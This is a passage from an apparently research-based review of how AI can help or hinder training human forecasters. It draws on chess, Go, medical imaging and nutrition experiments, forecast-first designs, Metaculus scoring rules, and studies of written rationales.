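| Yes | No | 71.0% |
| No | Yes | 75.5% |
| Yes | Yes | 81.3% |

Only the two groups without AI during the task show what novices could do unaided. Training with AI raised unaided accuracy by 3.2 percentage points (95% interval 0.2 to 6.3), or about one more correct diagnosis in 30. It also narrowed the average gap between a novice's confidence and accuracy from 13.6 points to 10.2. The group with AI throughout had the highest score, but the AI alone got 25 of the 30 scans right (83.3%), so those novices would have done slightly better by copying its answers.

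He and colleagues argue that AI training also taught novices when to overrule the AI, but the evidence for this is weak. Among novices who had AI during the task, those trained with it rejected fewer of its correct verdicts (15.5% against 22.8%), but both groups rejected about two-thirds of its wrong ones. The trained group looks better at catching errors only when the researchers count any cancer probability below 95% as a "benign" verdict. Under that rule, a novice who sees an 80% chance of cancer and answers "malignant" counts as overruling the AI.

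The AI might simply have given novices a list of features to look for. To test this, He and colleagues ran a second experiment with 240 new participants. One group's workshop showed only the outlined nodule and the probability. Another group had an ordinary workshop, then full AI help on the first 15 scans of the task. A control group never had AI. The table gives results for the last 15 scans, which everyone read without AI.

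| Earlier AI help | Correct diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 9.3 points |
| Outline and probability in the workshop | 82.4% | 9.6 points |
| Full readings on the first 15 scans | 87.7% | 6.6 points |

Seeing a probability beside the marked scan alone raised accuracy by 4.7 points (interval 0.7 to 8.6), though it didn't bring confidence closer to accuracy. He and colleagues call this effect smaller than that of the fuller training, but the fuller training raised accuracy by only 3.2 points in their first experiment. The two experiments used different people and scored different sets of scans, so we can't tell from them whether the extra features helped.

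The 9.9-point gain from using AI on the first 15 scans is surprising, because ready-made answers harmed learning in other experiments. He et al. point out that novices could still see the scan and compare it with the AI's verdict, and that a prize for the top 3% gave them a reason to think. They seem to have assessed the verdicts for themselves, since they rejected 76% of the wrong ones and only 14% of the correct ones.

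The control group may explain the result just as much, because it apparently received no answers to its first 15 scans and so couldn't correct its mistakes. But the pupils in Turkey who practised mathematics without AI had their books and notes. An AI that is right five times out of six is much better than no feedback, but it might not be better than a textbook or a teacher. Forecasters are often in the control group's position, because they make judgments for months before they learn any answers.

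After training with AI, groups of novices lost more accuracy to shared errors. He and colleagues calculated how often a majority vote among three novices would be right, and how often it would have been right if their errors had been independent. Before AI training, the vote was right 70.5% of the time, 5.1 points below the figure for independent errors. After AI training, it was right 73.3% of the time, but the shortfall had grown to 6.4 points. Probability-only training also increased the shortfall, from 5.2 to 5.8 points.

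Part of this shortfall exists because some scans are hard for everyone. The increase is small, and the groups still became more accurate. But if an office trained all its forecasters with the same AI, their average forecast might improve less than their individual ones. Help on the first 15 scans instead halved the shortfall to 2.6 points, perhaps partly because such accurate novices had fewer errors left to share.

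### Machines as opponents and reviewers

A chess computer offers practice without giving away the answer, because the player still has to choose every move. The first commercial models went on sale in Western Europe in 1977, but Soviet players could hardly get one until about 1989. In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) used this delay as a natural experiment, with data on about 20,000 players and 500,000 tournament games from 1970 to 2000.

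Access to chess computers raised players' Elo ratings, the standard measure of chess strength, by about 11 points. That increases a player's expected score against a previously equal opponent from 50% to about 51.6%. The benefit to users was probably larger, because the researchers knew where players lived but not who owned a computer. The timing supports the claim that computers caused the gain. Western and Soviet players had similar trends before 1977, Western players pulled ahead while only they had the machines, and the gap closed after 1989.

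Only players weaker than the best machine on sale benefited. The benefit was larger in countries that held few chess events relative to their number of players, which suggests that the computers replaced scarce human partners. An AI critic might likewise help an analyst who works alone more than one with a good team. In the Good Judgment Project, people forecast better in teams, but many offices have only one person covering a subject.

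Players with access to chess computers were less successful at exploiting an opponent's blunders, probably because the computers seldom made careless mistakes. A forecaster who practised only with a careful AI might similarly learn little about spotting lazy reasoning in a colleague's memo.

Go programs had a larger effect, because professionals used them to review their games. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, analysed 749,190 moves by 1,241 professionals from 2015 to 2019. The first public program stronger than the best human was released in February 2017. Tournament rules ban such programs during games, so any change in play reflects unaided performance.

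The researchers used a later program, Leela Zero, to estimate how much each move reduced a player's chance of winning compared with the best move available. Before the release, professionals lost an average of 2.47 percentage points per move over the first 30 moves of a game. After it, this fell by 0.76 points, or about 30%. The number of serious errors, which reduced the chance of winning by at least ten points, fell by about a third.

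Winning or losing a game of Go gives a player little information about any one of the hundred or so moves that led to the result. A Go program gives a winning probability for every move, along with alternatives the player may not have considered. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player in 2020, said this feedback had made it almost meaningless to replay games and argue over which move was the mistake, as players used to do.

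Choi and colleagues had no group of professionals without access to the programs, but several comparisons suggest that learning from AI caused the improvement. Players under 27, who probably used the programs more, improved by about 0.2 points per move more than older players. Chinese and Korean players improved more than Japanese players, who had taken up the programs more slowly. Crazy Stone, an older program much weaker than professionals, brought no improvement when it came out in 2015.

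Some of the gain may come from memorised openings. Leela Zero, which scored the moves, belongs to the same family of programs that players studied, so copying those programs' openings would earn a good score without deeper understanding. The extra gain among younger players shrank to 0.05 points per move over the first 180 moves, where memory helps less. Choi and colleagues think AI helps most in the opening because the position is most uncertain then. Both explanations could be true. Memorising a good first move is useful in Go because every game starts from an empty board, but forecasting questions don't repeat in the same way.

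### Revealing the move or pointing to the moment

Chess also provides evidence on how much an AI trainer should reveal. In *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*, Poulidis, Ge and colleagues had about 300 players, 36 of them with master titles, play full games. In some games, an AI showed the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it only warned that the moment was critical, and in the rest it gave no help.

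Both warning players and showing them the best move were better than giving no help. Showing the best move helped most on that move, but players then made more mistakes and took longer on the moves that followed. Warnings helped less at first but also improved later moves. Experts got more than 70% as much benefit from a warning as from being shown the best move, while weaker players needed more explicit help.

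Poulidis and colleagues think that being given a move interrupts a player's own thinking. The suggested move may also lead to a position the player can't handle. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, point out that the best move is only best if the player follows it up correctly, which a person may fail to do. A forecaster who adopts an AI's 35% estimate could have a similar problem when news arrives, because someone who doesn't know which facts produced the estimate can't easily tell how much to change it.

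The experiment measured later moves in the same game, not lasting skill. A 12-week training programme for more than 200 chess-club members, described in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, provides better evidence on lasting skill. Everyone played against a computer set to their level. *AI-Enabled Chess Training* explains that the platform alerted students when a position contained an important opportunity and let them choose a move. It then confirmed that they had found the best move or showed and explained what they had missed.

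Half the students, chosen at random, also had a button that revealed the best move at any time. They improved by 30% over the 12 weeks, while students who had only the warnings and feedback improved by 64%. A gap remained in tests weeks after training ended, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?*. This comparison measures the harm done by the button, but not how much the warnings helped, because both groups received them and had human coaches.

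The students with the button pressed it about five times a game in the first week and 11 times by the last. They also played 24% fewer training games, and many said that using it made success less satisfying. The harm came from asking for help on positions that were difficult but within the student's ability, while help on trivial or hopeless positions made little difference. Students who had spent more hours a week on chess before the study were harmed less, but stronger players were harmed no less than beginners. Asked what they would want in future training, 40% of the students with the button chose no tips at all, the most popular answer (Glessmer, 2026).

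### How far forecasting meets the conditions

Learners in these chess and Go studies could quickly find out how good a decision had been. A student in the training programme saw the best move seconds after missing it, and a professional could check every move of a game the same evening. Forecasters often wait months for such feedback. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human–AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) note that research on working with AI has paid comparatively little attention to decisions with delayed outcomes and several AI agents.

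An AI's forecast could provide some of the missing feedback, much as a Go program's winning probability does. Suppose an event has a true chance of 20%. Its outcome, recorded as 0 or 1, estimates that chance with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. If the AI's probability is typically off by 10 points, comparing a person's forecast with it is as informative as seeing the outcomes of 16 similar events, because (40/10)² = 16.

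AI works as a trainer only if its errors vary from question to question. A learner could pick up any constant bias, as doctors seem to have done with the opioid prompts, so training should also use real outcomes.

If forecasting resembles chess and Go, the AI also needs to be better than the learner. Chess computers helped only weaker players, and the Go program Crazy Stone didn't help professionals. The best AI systems now roughly match superforecasters, so they may be good enough to train most analysts. But the results from chess and Go give little reason to expect them to improve the best forecasters.

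Chess and Go players also know that they will have to play without AI. One student in the training programme admitted that the button "won't win me games against humans later on". An analyst who expects to have AI every working day has less reason to resist using it. Most of these learners had chosen to improve. They were club players, professionals who earned money by winning, or trainees competing for a prize. Staff whose manager sends them on a forecasting course may put in less effort, so the results probably overstate what they would gain.

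### Practice on resolved questions

Forecasters could get answers within minutes by practising on questions that have already resolved. The hospital experiments worked similarly. Doctors had classed a nodule as benign only after three years without significant change, but a novice could learn from the case in a few minutes because the outcome was already known.

For each question, the trainee would get articles and statistics published before the question opened. The trainee would choose a base rate, adjust it and state a probability. The trainer would then reveal the outcome and the forecast an AI had made at the time, with the AI's reasons.

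A trainee who spends ten minutes on each question could finish 250 in about 42 hours of work, while the Good Judgment Project's committed volunteers would have needed at least four years.

If an AI was trained after a practice question resolved, its training data may include the outcome, and hindsight would then improve both its probability and its reasons. The trainer would have to use forecasts recorded before the question resolved, or an older model that can search only for material from before that date. Whoever selects the articles for trainees to read must also avoid choosing them because they turned out to be right. Obscure questions make better practice because trainees may remember famous outcomes.

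The mix of questions matters too. Half the scans in He and colleagues' task were malignant, which is useful for learning to tell the two kinds apart but would give a false idea of how common cancer is. A collection of memorable coups and election upsets would similarly teach forecasters to expect too many surprises. Using every question from a past tournament, including those where nothing happened, would largely avoid this problem.

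Trainees would also need to decide which forecasts to review. Riedl and Bogert's *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity* used data on 52,000 online chess players and found that AI feedback on failures improved later play, while feedback on successes made it worse. The players were far more likely to ask for feedback after a success. But failure is harder to identify in forecasting, where a bad score on one question may just be bad luck. Trainees would do better to review the questions on which their forecasts were furthest from a good archived forecast, whatever the outcome.

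This kind of practice would leave some parts of the job untrained. A novice reading a CT scan has much of the evidence in front of them, but a forecaster has to find it. People given a ready-made file wouldn't practise finding evidence or choosing what to ask. A trainer could release old news in stages so that people practised updating, but they wouldn't have to keep checking the news for three months. Resolved questions seem best suited to practising how to choose a base rate and make a first estimate from it. The Good Judgment Project's results suggest that this is also the part of forecasting most like a skill.

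## Forecasting before seeing the AI's answer

In a forecast-first design, a person records a judgment before seeing the AI's and may then revise it. Trainees would do this when practising on resolved questions, and forecasters can do it on live ones. There is decent evidence that this reduces over-reliance on the AI, but very little so far that it helps people forecast well on their own later.

### Anchoring and the weight of advice

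Anchoring is people's tendency to move their estimates towards a number they have already seen. An analyst who would have put the chance of a coup at 15% may settle on 35% after seeing an AI forecast of 40%, and believe the 35% is an independent view. When a superforecaster on ForecastBench wrote that a displayed market price of 36% was about right, nobody could tell what that person would have estimated without seeing the price. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites earlier work in which people made better decisions if they saw an AI's recommendation only after deciding for themselves.

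A recorded first forecast also makes it possible to measure how far the advice moved someone:

weight of advice = (final forecast − first forecast) / (advice − first forecast)

If a forecaster starts at 30%, sees advice of 70% and moves to 50%, the weight on the advice is (50 − 30)/(70 − 30) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the forecaster ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it. The measure becomes erratic when the advice is close to the first forecast. Someone who starts at 68%, sees 70% and ends at 71% gets a weight of 1.5.

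Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, measured these weights in an online forecasting game that 69 people played as part of a university course. The players acted as city managers and forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a grant programme. In each round they made a first forecast, saw advice and made a final forecast. The advice was labelled as coming from the organisation's own AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert, but the researchers had written all of it in advance.

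| Label on the advice | Weight that best fits all rounds together | Weight of advice averaged over people |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation's AI | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.44 |

The organisation's AI comes first in one column and last in the other. Rounds in which the advice was far from the first forecast count for more in the left column. Suppose a player moves 80 units towards advice 100 units away, then ignores advice 10 units away. The two weights, 0.8 and 0, average 0.4, but the single weight that best fits both rounds is 0.79. The gap between the columns therefore suggests that people moved a larger share of the way towards advice that was further from their first forecast.

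The experiment doesn't show that people trust one source more than another. Each label appeared alone in only two rounds, with different tasks in a fixed order, and the 95% intervals in the left column mostly overlap (0.42 to 0.79 for the organisation's AI, 0.36 to 0.70 for the personal one). When players saw advice from both AIs at once, they gave a weight of 0.37 to the organisation's AI, 0.28 to the personal AI and 0.35 to their own first forecast.

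The best weight to give the AI's forecast depends on how its accuracy compares with the analyst's. Suppose the AI's typical error is half the size of the analyst's, and their errors are unrelated. If the AI's average squared error is 1, the analyst's is 4. The best weight on the AI is 0.8, which gives an average squared error of 0.8. With a weight of 0.4, roughly what the players averaged, the error would be 1.6, worse than copying the AI. A forecast-first rule can therefore reduce accuracy if people give their own first forecast too much weight. An organisation can avoid this by keeping the analyst's first forecast for training and basing its decisions on a better-weighted combination of that forecast and the AI's.

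### Following wrong advice less often

Doctors sometimes use checklists or a deliberate pause to interrupt a hasty diagnosis. Buçinca and colleagues adapted this idea to AI advice and tested it online with 199 people. For each pictured meal, participants picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and swapped it for something with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested swaps and explained them, but it misidentified the highest-carbohydrate ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

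Some people saw the suggestion immediately. Others either had to decide before seeing it and could then revise their choice, had to wait 30 seconds for it, or had to click a button to ask for it. The table combines these three designs and covers only the choice of which ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Decide first, wait or ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
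| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

The three designs reduced over-reliance by 16 percentage points, but when the AI was wrong, people using them still did much worse than people with no AI. The designs also did not clearly improve accuracy across all meals. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people using them chose the right ingredient about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for people who saw the suggestion immediately. They seem to have rejected more of the AI's good advice as well as more of its mistakes. On the harder task of getting the whole swap right, the difference in over-reliance was only four points and could easily be due to chance.

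Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three designs, so deciding first may work no better than a 30-second pause. People also tended to give the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so staff may resent a forecast-first rule even if it helps them. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy mental effort got the whole swap right 11% of the time with the three designs and 2% with immediate suggestions. For people who enjoy it less, the figures were 6% and 3%, which was not a significant difference.

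Deciding first may be more useful in forecasting than in choosing ingredients, because people can compare the AI's probability with their own recorded forecast. A gap of 30 percentage points is a good reason to reread the question and look for something the person or the AI missed. But the experiment took about 15 minutes and participants were not tested afterwards without the AI, so it provides no evidence about lasting skill.

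### Choosing first without learning

In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) tested learning directly in three experiments. Participants compared pairs of meals and said which had more carbohydrate, fat, protein or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, such as avocados being high in fat. Each fact came up in three questions about different meals. The first tested what participants already knew, the second came with some form of help, and the third tested what they had learned.

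Every experiment compared one kind of AI help with two kinds of feedback. For some facts, people answered and then saw only "Correct" or "Not quite". For others, they also got a one-sentence explanation. Earlier research had found that people learned no more from being told only whether they were right than from no feedback at all, but learned a good deal from the explanation.

Gajos and Mamykina measured improvement as a share of the improvement possible. Someone who goes from 50% correct to 75% gets 0.5, because they have closed half the gap to a perfect score. If the score falls, Gajos and Mamykina divide the fall by the starting score. In the table, "Immediate benefit" is the improvement while people had the AI's help, and the other columns show improvement on the later test.

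| AI help | Immediate benefit | Learning with the AI | Learning from bare feedback | Learning from feedback with an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation before choosing (251 people) | 0.341 | 0.206 | 0.189 | 0.325 |
| Own choice first, then recommendation and explanation (268 people) | 0.391 | 0.121 | 0.157 | 0.354 |
| Explanation only, before choosing (221 people) | 0.422 | 0.342 | 0.138 | 0.320 |

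All three kinds of help led to better choices at the time. People who saw a recommendation and explanation before choosing learned no more than people who got feedback alone. People who chose before seeing the AI's recommendation didn't learn either, though Gajos and Mamykina had expected them to. People learned only when the AI gave an explanation and left them to work out the answer, and they learned about as much as people who got feedback with an explanation. A repeat of the third experiment with about 300 new people supported the same conclusions.

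It is puzzling that choosing first failed, because feedback with an explanation followed almost the same order. In both cases, people answered and then read the same sentence about avocados. But people who got feedback knew for certain whether they had been right, while people who got the AI's recommendations had been told that it was right "most of the time but not always", although it was in fact always correct. People may also have read the text more carefully when it looked like feedback than when it looked like optional advice, or trusted it more when it didn't come from an AI. Gajos and Mamykina also suggest that people may have accepted or rejected the recommendation without thinking about the reasons for it.

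People learned a lot when they made an attempt and then saw a trusted correction, but very little when they saw an AI's opinion instead, so these results don't show that attempting first is useless. This is a problem for forecasters, because they can get only the AI's opinion on the day they make a forecast.

Showing people an AI's reasons without its recommendation looks more promising. Gajos and Mamykina borrowed the idea from research on navigation aids. People who saw their position on a map found their way just as well without arrows showing them where to turn, and they learned more about the area. Chess players also benefited on later moves when an AI warned them that a position was critical but didn't reveal the best move.

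A forecasting assistant could work in a similar way. If asked whether a coalition government will fall this year, it could report that 5 of 20 similar coalitions fell within a year and that one party has just lost its leader, but give no probability. The forecaster would still have to decide whether those 20 cases are a fair comparison and how much the loss of the leader should change the estimate. But the assistant would have found the base rate, and finding it is probably the most teachable part of forecasting. A learner might do better to look for a base rate first, then read the AI's evidence, and see its probability last. Nobody has tested this sequence on forecasters.

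The experiments leave plenty of doubt about how well this would work. The typical participant finished in six minutes, so the test of learning came almost immediately. People learned facts about food, which is quite different from learning how far to adjust a base rate. Because the AI was always right, the experiments don't show what people would learn from misleading explanations. Green arrows on the screen pointed to the explanation in the third experiment but to the recommended answer in the other two, which may have affected what people read. People who enjoy mental effort also learned more from explanations alone (0.388) than people who enjoy it less (0.255).

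*Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) may explain such results by distinguishing tasks that people can complete by copying an AI's answer from tasks that force them to check the evidence. Suppose a trial in trained athletes finds that a sports drink improves performance, and someone claims that it helps adults who rarely exercise. A person can copy the AI's verdict that the evidence is insufficient without reading about the trial. But to say which change to the trial would alter the verdict, the person has to notice that the trial studied athletes rather than adults who rarely exercise.

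A manager could ask a forecaster similar questions, such as what news would move the forecast by 20 points. According to Trattner's theory, people learn from checking, whatever prompts it, provided they later get a correct explanation. The theory predicts that people may learn more from an AI they know to be fallible than from one that is always right, because they check the fallible one more often. Trattner has so far explored this prediction only in simulations. If he is right, people learn from making a first forecast only if they examine the evidence to reach it.

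### Evidence before the AI's verdict

A trial described in Trattner (2026), *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, randomly assigned 552 US adults to practise judging ten health claims in one of three ways. One group used an AI that gave its answer first, another used an AI that presented evidence first, and the third practised with sources and no AI. A median of eight days later, 474 of them came back and judged 16 new claims, with cards summarising the evidence but no AI answer.

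People who had practised with evidence first did no better than those who had seen the answer first. The odds ratio for a correct judgment was 0.79 (95% interval 0.62 to 1.00, p = 0.052), where a value below 1 means the answer-first group did better. If that group got 70% of claims right, the estimate for the evidence-first group would be about 65%, with an interval from about 59% to 70%. The trial therefore shows no sign of a benefit, and a sizeable harm remains possible. It also doesn't show that the two methods are equally good, because a test of whether they were within five percentage points of each other was inconclusive.

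The two AI conditions differed in more than the order of evidence and answer. Evidence-first participants had to commit to a judgment before the AI revealed its own, and the groups also had different chances to revise and saw different feedback. To isolate the effect of order, both groups would need the same sources, explanations, number of judgments, chances to revise and amount of feedback. Without those controls, one part of the evidence-first condition could have helped while another did harm.

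An extra attempt and a chance to correct it should help people learn, so the lack of any advantage is still discouraging. In a test straight after practice, the evidence-first group was also slightly less accurate than the other group on the claims it judged without AI (64.3% compared with 69.2%). Both groups had been more accurate on the four claims they judged with AI just before (92.1% and 88.6%). But the assisted claims all came first, so tiredness or practice could explain part of the drop in accuracy, and its size doesn't measure how much people depended on the AI.

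Judging whether evidence supports a health claim is closer to forecasting than comparing avocados with beans is, because people must decide how much the evidence proves. But participants practiced on only ten claims, and the AI's verdicts were always correct. Analysts who forecast first on every question for a year might still learn something that this trial was too short to detect.

### How a platform hides the crowd's forecast

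Forecasting platforms have a similar problem with human forecasts. Metaculus combines its users' latest forecasts into a "Community Prediction", which is usually better than most of the individual forecasts. According to its *FAQ*, Metaculus currently hides this figure for a while after a question opens, because the first few forecasts might bias later ones. Users can also hide it in their settings.

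Hiding the figure also discourages copying. Metaculus's *Scores FAQ* says that people could score decently by always copying the Community Prediction, so Metaculus hides it for a significant period at the start of many tournament questions. Some questions give extra weight, up to 100%, to forecasting during this period. At 100%, only forecasts standing in the hidden period count towards a person's coverage, Metaculus's measure of how much of the time a question is open they have a forecast on it.

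Hiding the crowd's forecast isn't enough to make people think for themselves. Metaculus normally averages a person's score over the whole life of a question. Its Baseline score gives 0 points for a forecast of 50% and 68 points for a forecast of 80% if the event happens. Suppose a question stays open for 100 days and the crowd's forecast, 80%, is hidden for the first five. If the event happens, someone who enters 50% without thinking and copies the crowd on day six would get about 65 points, about three fewer than someone who worked out 80% on the first day.

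Metaculus can close this loophole with a "spot" score, which counts only the forecast standing at one moment, usually when the crowd's forecast appears. Under that rule, the careless forecaster would get 0 points and the careful one 68. Hiding the Community Prediction, which leaves out bots by default, protects people from anchoring on the crowd. But they can still ask an AI in another window, so avoiding its influence depends on their choosing not to consult one.

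### Careless first forecasts

An office that requires a first forecast will face the same problem. Busy analysts can type 50%, repeat last month's number or get a figure from a different AI. The office would then record independent judgments that nobody made. Its weight-of-advice figures would also be misleading. If an analyst types 50%, sees the AI's 70% and submits 70%, the weight is 1, which looks like great trust in the AI but may only mean that the analyst never formed an opinion.

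The simplest remedy is to score the first forecast. In Liu and Sinchaisri's game, the first forecast counted for 25% of the points in each round and the final forecast counted for the rest. Scoring gives people a reason to try, though nobody has tested what share of the points would be enough. It wouldn't stop people from secretly using another AI for the first forecast, and might encourage them to. Requiring a written reason could make careless forecasts harder to submit, but an AI can write the reason too.

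Scored first forecasts would also give the office a running record of what its analysts can do before they see the AI's number. The record might understate their ability, because people may not try as hard when they expect help in a minute. It would also be too noisy to show a small decline in one analyst's skill, but it would be more useful for comparing several analysts who answer the same questions.

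Asking for a first forecast on every question may also wear people out. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, studied people making a series of personal finance decisions with an AI. Those who considered themselves experts accepted less of its advice over the series, even though the advice was always sound. The decline was smaller when the AI sometimes withheld its advice. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the decline to the effort of repeatedly reconciling the AI's advice with one's own judgment. An office could therefore require a careful first forecast on a random fifth of its questions and let people start from the AI's number on the rest.

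Another possibility is to make the AI slightly harder to reach. In some rounds of Liu and Sinchaisri's game, players could see the personal AI's advice only if they typed a code within a few seconds. They obtained the advice in 51% of rounds when the code had four characters and in 25% when it had ten, though some players tried and failed. Across the ten rounds that required a code, 20 of the 69 players never obtained the advice and three always did. A small obstacle like this would leave some people making many forecasts alone and others almost none, so it can't replace a rule for people who need the practice.

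## Requiring written reasons and giving feedback

A rationale is a written statement of the reasons for a forecast. It can help show whether an analyst who typed 50% had thought about the question, and colleagues can criticise it months before anyone knows the outcome. Forecasting tournaments provide good evidence on which kinds of reasons tend to accompany accurate forecasts, and one large experiment tested what happens when organisers reward people for their reasoning. Most of this evidence dates from before AI could write the reasons.

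### What a rationale is for

Suppose two analysts both give a 35% chance that a coalition government will fall this year. One writes:

> Five of 20 similar coalitions fell within a year, so I start at 25%. The junior party has just lost its leader, and both candidates to replace her oppose the budget, so I go up to 35%. If the budget passes in June, I will drop to 15%.

The other writes:

> The coalition is obviously under strain. The partners have never trusted each other, and many commentators expect a crisis. But governments often muddle through, so a lot will depend on events.

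A colleague can look up the 20 cases in the good rationale, and might object that half of them come from countries with very different election rules. They can also ask why losing a leader changes the forecast by ten percentage points. A critic can't check anything in the poor rationale, which would fit a forecast of 20% or 70% equally well.

The good rationale is also more useful once the outcome is known. The government's fall or survival is weak evidence of whether 35% was right, but the rationale includes smaller claims that are easier to judge. If the party's new leader backs the budget, the analyst misread the party, even if the government later falls over a corruption scandal. Without a written record, the analyst might misremember having expected the scandal.

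### Which reasons go with accurate forecasts

*Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) showed that a computer could identify skilled forecasters from their writing alone, on a geopolitical forecasting site and among financial analysts. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked at what the better forecasters wrote. They took 55,463 forecasts with rationales from the Good Judgment Project, had the language model GPT-4o rate each rationale from 0 to 2 on 60 features, such as statistical reasoning and reliance on gut feeling, and combined the ratings into a single score.

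That score had a correlation of 0.19 with how far a forecast beat the median of the 11 forecasts before it, and 0.51 with a person's average accuracy over a season. It therefore accounts for about 4% of the variation between single forecasts and 26% of the variation between forecasters, whose averages are less affected by luck.

Forecasts tended to be better when the number matched the stated reasons and when the reasons were concrete and factual. They tended to be worse when the writer oversimplified, considered evidence for only one side or sounded extremely confident. People explained causes in 77% of rationales but used statistical reasoning, such as finding a base rate, in only 19%.

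The rationale score was much more useful for identifying bad forecasts than for identifying the best ones. Forecasts in the lowest-scoring ninth had Brier scores 0.13 worse than the recent crowd's, and those in the third-lowest ninth were only 0.04 worse. Above that, higher rationale scores made little difference. A manager could therefore use rationales to find forecasts that need another look, but past accuracy is a better basis for choosing the best forecasters when they have a record. From one season to the next, past accuracy had a correlation of 0.70 with later accuracy, compared with 0.55 for the rationale score.

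Human readers did worse than the AI at judging rationales in the tournament. Trained forecasters rated 5,190 rationales for usefulness, and their average ratings correlated at 0.07 with accuracy, compared with 0.23 for the AI-based score. The raters strongly favoured long rationales, although length was practically unrelated to accuracy. They also gave almost no weight to extreme confidence, which was one of the best signs of an inaccurate forecast.

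The comparison was unfair to the human raters because only GPT-4o saw each forecast's probability. The raters therefore could not judge whether the probability fit the reasons. Karvetski and colleagues had also fitted their score to past accuracy, a form of training the raters lacked. In a separate forecasting study whose questions resolved in 2025, people's ratings of a rationale's helpfulness predicted the accuracy of single forecasts slightly better than the AI-based score did (0.19 against 0.16).

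The 2025 study also helps rule out the possibility that GPT-4o remembered how the tournament's questions had turned out. GPT-4o's training data ended in 2023, yet the score worked nearly as well on the new questions. But these results are all correlations. Good forecasters may write good rationales because they are good forecasters, in which case teaching others to write the same way would not improve their forecasts.

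### Rewarding reasons or accuracy

An experiment by the Good Judgment Project comes closer to answering this. In its final season, 2014–15, the project gave 1,850 volunteers the same training and randomly assigned them to one of three scoring systems. One group was accountable only for the accuracy of its forecasts, another only for its process, meaning how it went about forecasting, and the third for both equally.

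Half of the process score came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier seasons, such as updating often, linking to sources and reading news stories on the site. The other half came from trained forecasters, an average of about 11 per rationale, who rated the rationales without seeing the probabilities. The table shows the accuracy score of each group's average forecast (lower is better) and how often people who read the group's rationales changed their own forecasts.

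| Scored on | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Readings that changed the reader's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.14 | 8.2% |
| Accuracy and process | 0.15 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.165 | 10.6% |

Rewarding process alone led to less accurate group forecasts but more persuasive rationales. Readers who changed their forecasts improved them 85% of the time, and each change helped about as much whichever group had written the rationale. People scored on both accuracy and process were individually about as accurate as those scored on accuracy alone. An office that wants good written reasons can probably reward them with little loss of accuracy, as long as it rewards accuracy too.

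In all three groups, people who more often reported using the methods from their training made better forecasts. Yet the group with the strongest incentive to use those methods did worst. Perhaps careful people both use the methods and forecast well, while people who use them to earn points benefit less from them. An office that paid analysts for the features Karvetski and colleagues identified could get similarly disappointing results.

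The harm to individuals was small, though. People scored on process had Brier scores about 0.009 worse than people scored on accuracy, and another measure of error showed no clear difference. The accuracy group may have pulled further ahead on later questions because its members learned their Brier scores whenever a question resolved. People scored on process learned the outcomes but had to wait until the season ended for their detailed accuracy scores.

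Every group could write rationales, so the experiment can't show whether writing them makes people forecast better. Accountability may also not help with much geopolitical forecasting, which is both highly random and politically charged. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation that Tetlock supervised, found that holding people accountable generally didn't improve their judgment on tasks with either trait, and sometimes made it worse.

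### When AI writes the reasons

The tournament's volunteers had to write their own rationales, but an analyst today can get one from a chatbot in seconds, with a base rate, a counterargument and a list of events to watch. In the bot tournament that Dhawka and colleagues studied, the bots posted a rationale with each forecast in the question's public discussion, so any participant could copy one without writing a prompt.

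A good rationale therefore no longer shows that the person who submitted it can forecast. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González et al., 2026) discusses Anderson and Zaza's term for this problem, "fluent dependence", which is using AI to produce work that meets the standard without having the ability the work seems to show. A manager impressed by length, as the tournament's raters were, will be easy to fool.

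Reading an AI's reasons can also make people's judgment worse. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which AI explanations improved laypeople's diagnoses by about 13% when the AI was right and worsened them by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing explanation. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations lowered the students' accuracy, and correct ones didn't significantly raise it. If forecasting is similar, a fluent rationale will do little to help a new analyst notice that the AI's probability is wrong.

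A manager could ask analysts to explain some forecasts aloud, for example by asking which 20 coalitions they counted and what they would have forecast if the party's leader had stayed. An analyst who pasted in the AI's answer unread will struggle. One who studied it carefully may do well and will have learned something about the question, but won't have practised finding a base rate. Some people will also do well just because they talk well. Ten minutes on each of 40 questions a year would take less than seven hours per analyst, and the manager could save time by choosing a few questions at random.

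Analysts could also keep dated notes, saving their base rate and first estimate before they consult the AI, then recording what changed their minds. A date shows when someone saved a note but not who wrote it, so the notes are more useful for helping analysts see how their thinking changed than for helping managers catch dishonesty. Nobody seems to have tested whether oral explanations or dated notes help forecasters keep their skill.

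### AI that questions a forecaster's reasons

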